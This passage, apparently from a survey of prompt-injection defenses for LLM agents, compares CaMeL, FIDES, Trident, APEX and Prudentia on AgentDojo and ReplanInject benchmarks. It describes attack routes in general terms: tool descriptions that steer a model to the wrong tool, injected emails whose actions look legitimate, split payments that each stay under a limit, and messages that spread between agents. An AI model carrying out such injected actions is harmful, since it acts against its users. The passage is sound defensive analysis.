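CaMeL stopped every attack but also failed about half of the ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) similarly found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

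Trident's developers wrote ReplanInject, and 43 of its 45 tasks leave part of the plan to outside content, so a design that fixes its plan before reading that content is almost certain to score poorly. With Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of attacked tasks, compared with 64.4% for Trident. With GPT-4.1, an AgentDojo run cost about ten times as much with Trident as with the undefended agent. If users reject every request that shows the attacker's action, no attack on ReplanInject succeeds against either design, but real users are less attentive.

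The developers deliberately left out the newest models, which resist the usual injections. Separation would show less benefit for such models on these benchmarks, but it might still make some tasks fail. *APEX* (2026) tries to avoid these failures by protecting the point of execution without tracking data through the whole agent. It reports the lowest attack success of the defenses it compares on six benchmarks, with high task completion.

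### Boundaries that the designs leave open

The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* sorts failures by the boundary at which isolation first breaks. It distinguishes the boundaries between user and agent, agent and tools, agent and execution, one agent and another, and the whole system and its environment.

CaMeL, FIDES and Trident mostly guard against what tools return. The survey describes attacks that use a tool's description to steer the model toward the wrong tool before any tool has run. Kolluri and colleagues exclude malicious descriptions from the attacks they consider, and Trident assumes that tools work as specified. Neither assumption is safe for an agent that gets its tools from an open market.

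Failures between agents spread through messages and shared memory. One agent may treat another's message as trusted reasoning, then summarize and store it, which makes it much harder to remove than in a single agent. Failures also occur where model output is executed, because harnesses run what the model writes without enough checking. The survey cites evidence that models trained to refuse in chat remain vulnerable when they operate a browser.

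Trident's rules can take earlier calls into account, unlike rules that check one call at a time, so they can block a series of payments that are each under a limit but together exceed it. But whoever writes the rules has to anticipate the sequence, and most of Trident's tests involved one agent doing one task.

### The objection from flexibility

People use agents largely because they can't list every step in advance. The steps here depend on the caterer's email, so a design that fixes the plan before reading it blocks the attacks but doesn't get the work done. For a request like "do what Jane's email says", *Trident* concedes that no policy can always distinguish what the user meant from what an attacker wants.

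Doshi and colleagues accept less autonomy in return for guarantees, and argue that narrow agents are easier to secure and still useful. Some evidence supports them. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the rules and designed to plan within them. They tested it on a benchmark where the user's only tasks are posting a comment and upvoting a post. Prudentia stopped every attack without asking the user anything, and completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent. But these two tasks are a very small sample of office work, and neither requires the agent to act on what it reads.

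Kolluri and colleagues also dispute how others measure the performance agents lose under the rules. An unprotected agent scores well in benchmarks because nobody has to approve its actions, but many real products ask the user before each consequential step. The researchers instead counted the AgentDojo tasks that an agent could finish without any approvals. By this measure, the rules make agents more independent. Using the model o3-mini, an agent that must ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without approval, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

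The argument is convincing for companies that would otherwise require approval. It is weaker for the many developers who, as Doshi and colleagues observe, already let coding agents act with little oversight. For them, a rule that blocks a task is a loss. Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on what the agent reads, so the size of the loss depends on how much of people's work resembles those 20.

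### What a tool call reveals about its purpose

Software at a boundary can check a call's arguments, the labels on its data and earlier calls, but it can't infer the user's intentions from them.

| Tool call | What software can check | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | Whether the payee is on file and the total is under the limit | Whether the company owes the money |
| Email a patient's results | Whether every recipient may read them | Whether sending them helps with the patient's care |
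| Delete a file | Whether the file belongs to the user | Whether the user wants it gone |
| Search for a home address | Whether this agent may search for addresses | Why the user wants to find the person |

A harmful call is easiest to recognize when it contains something foreign, such as an attacker's account number, but a call that deletes the user's own file contains nothing foreign. Even with account numbers to check, most of the attacks that got past Trident when the user approved everything came from tasks in which an email or document specified what to do. In those tasks, the attacker's action looked like another of the specified actions.

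Developers can sometimes replace a judgment about a user's purpose with a rule that software can check. For example, they might let a payroll agent look up addresses only for current employees, and only to fill in tax forms. A man trying to find his former partner's address would then usually fail. But if she works at the same company and he works in payroll, his search passes every check, and the agent can stop it only if its model infers his purpose from what he wrote.
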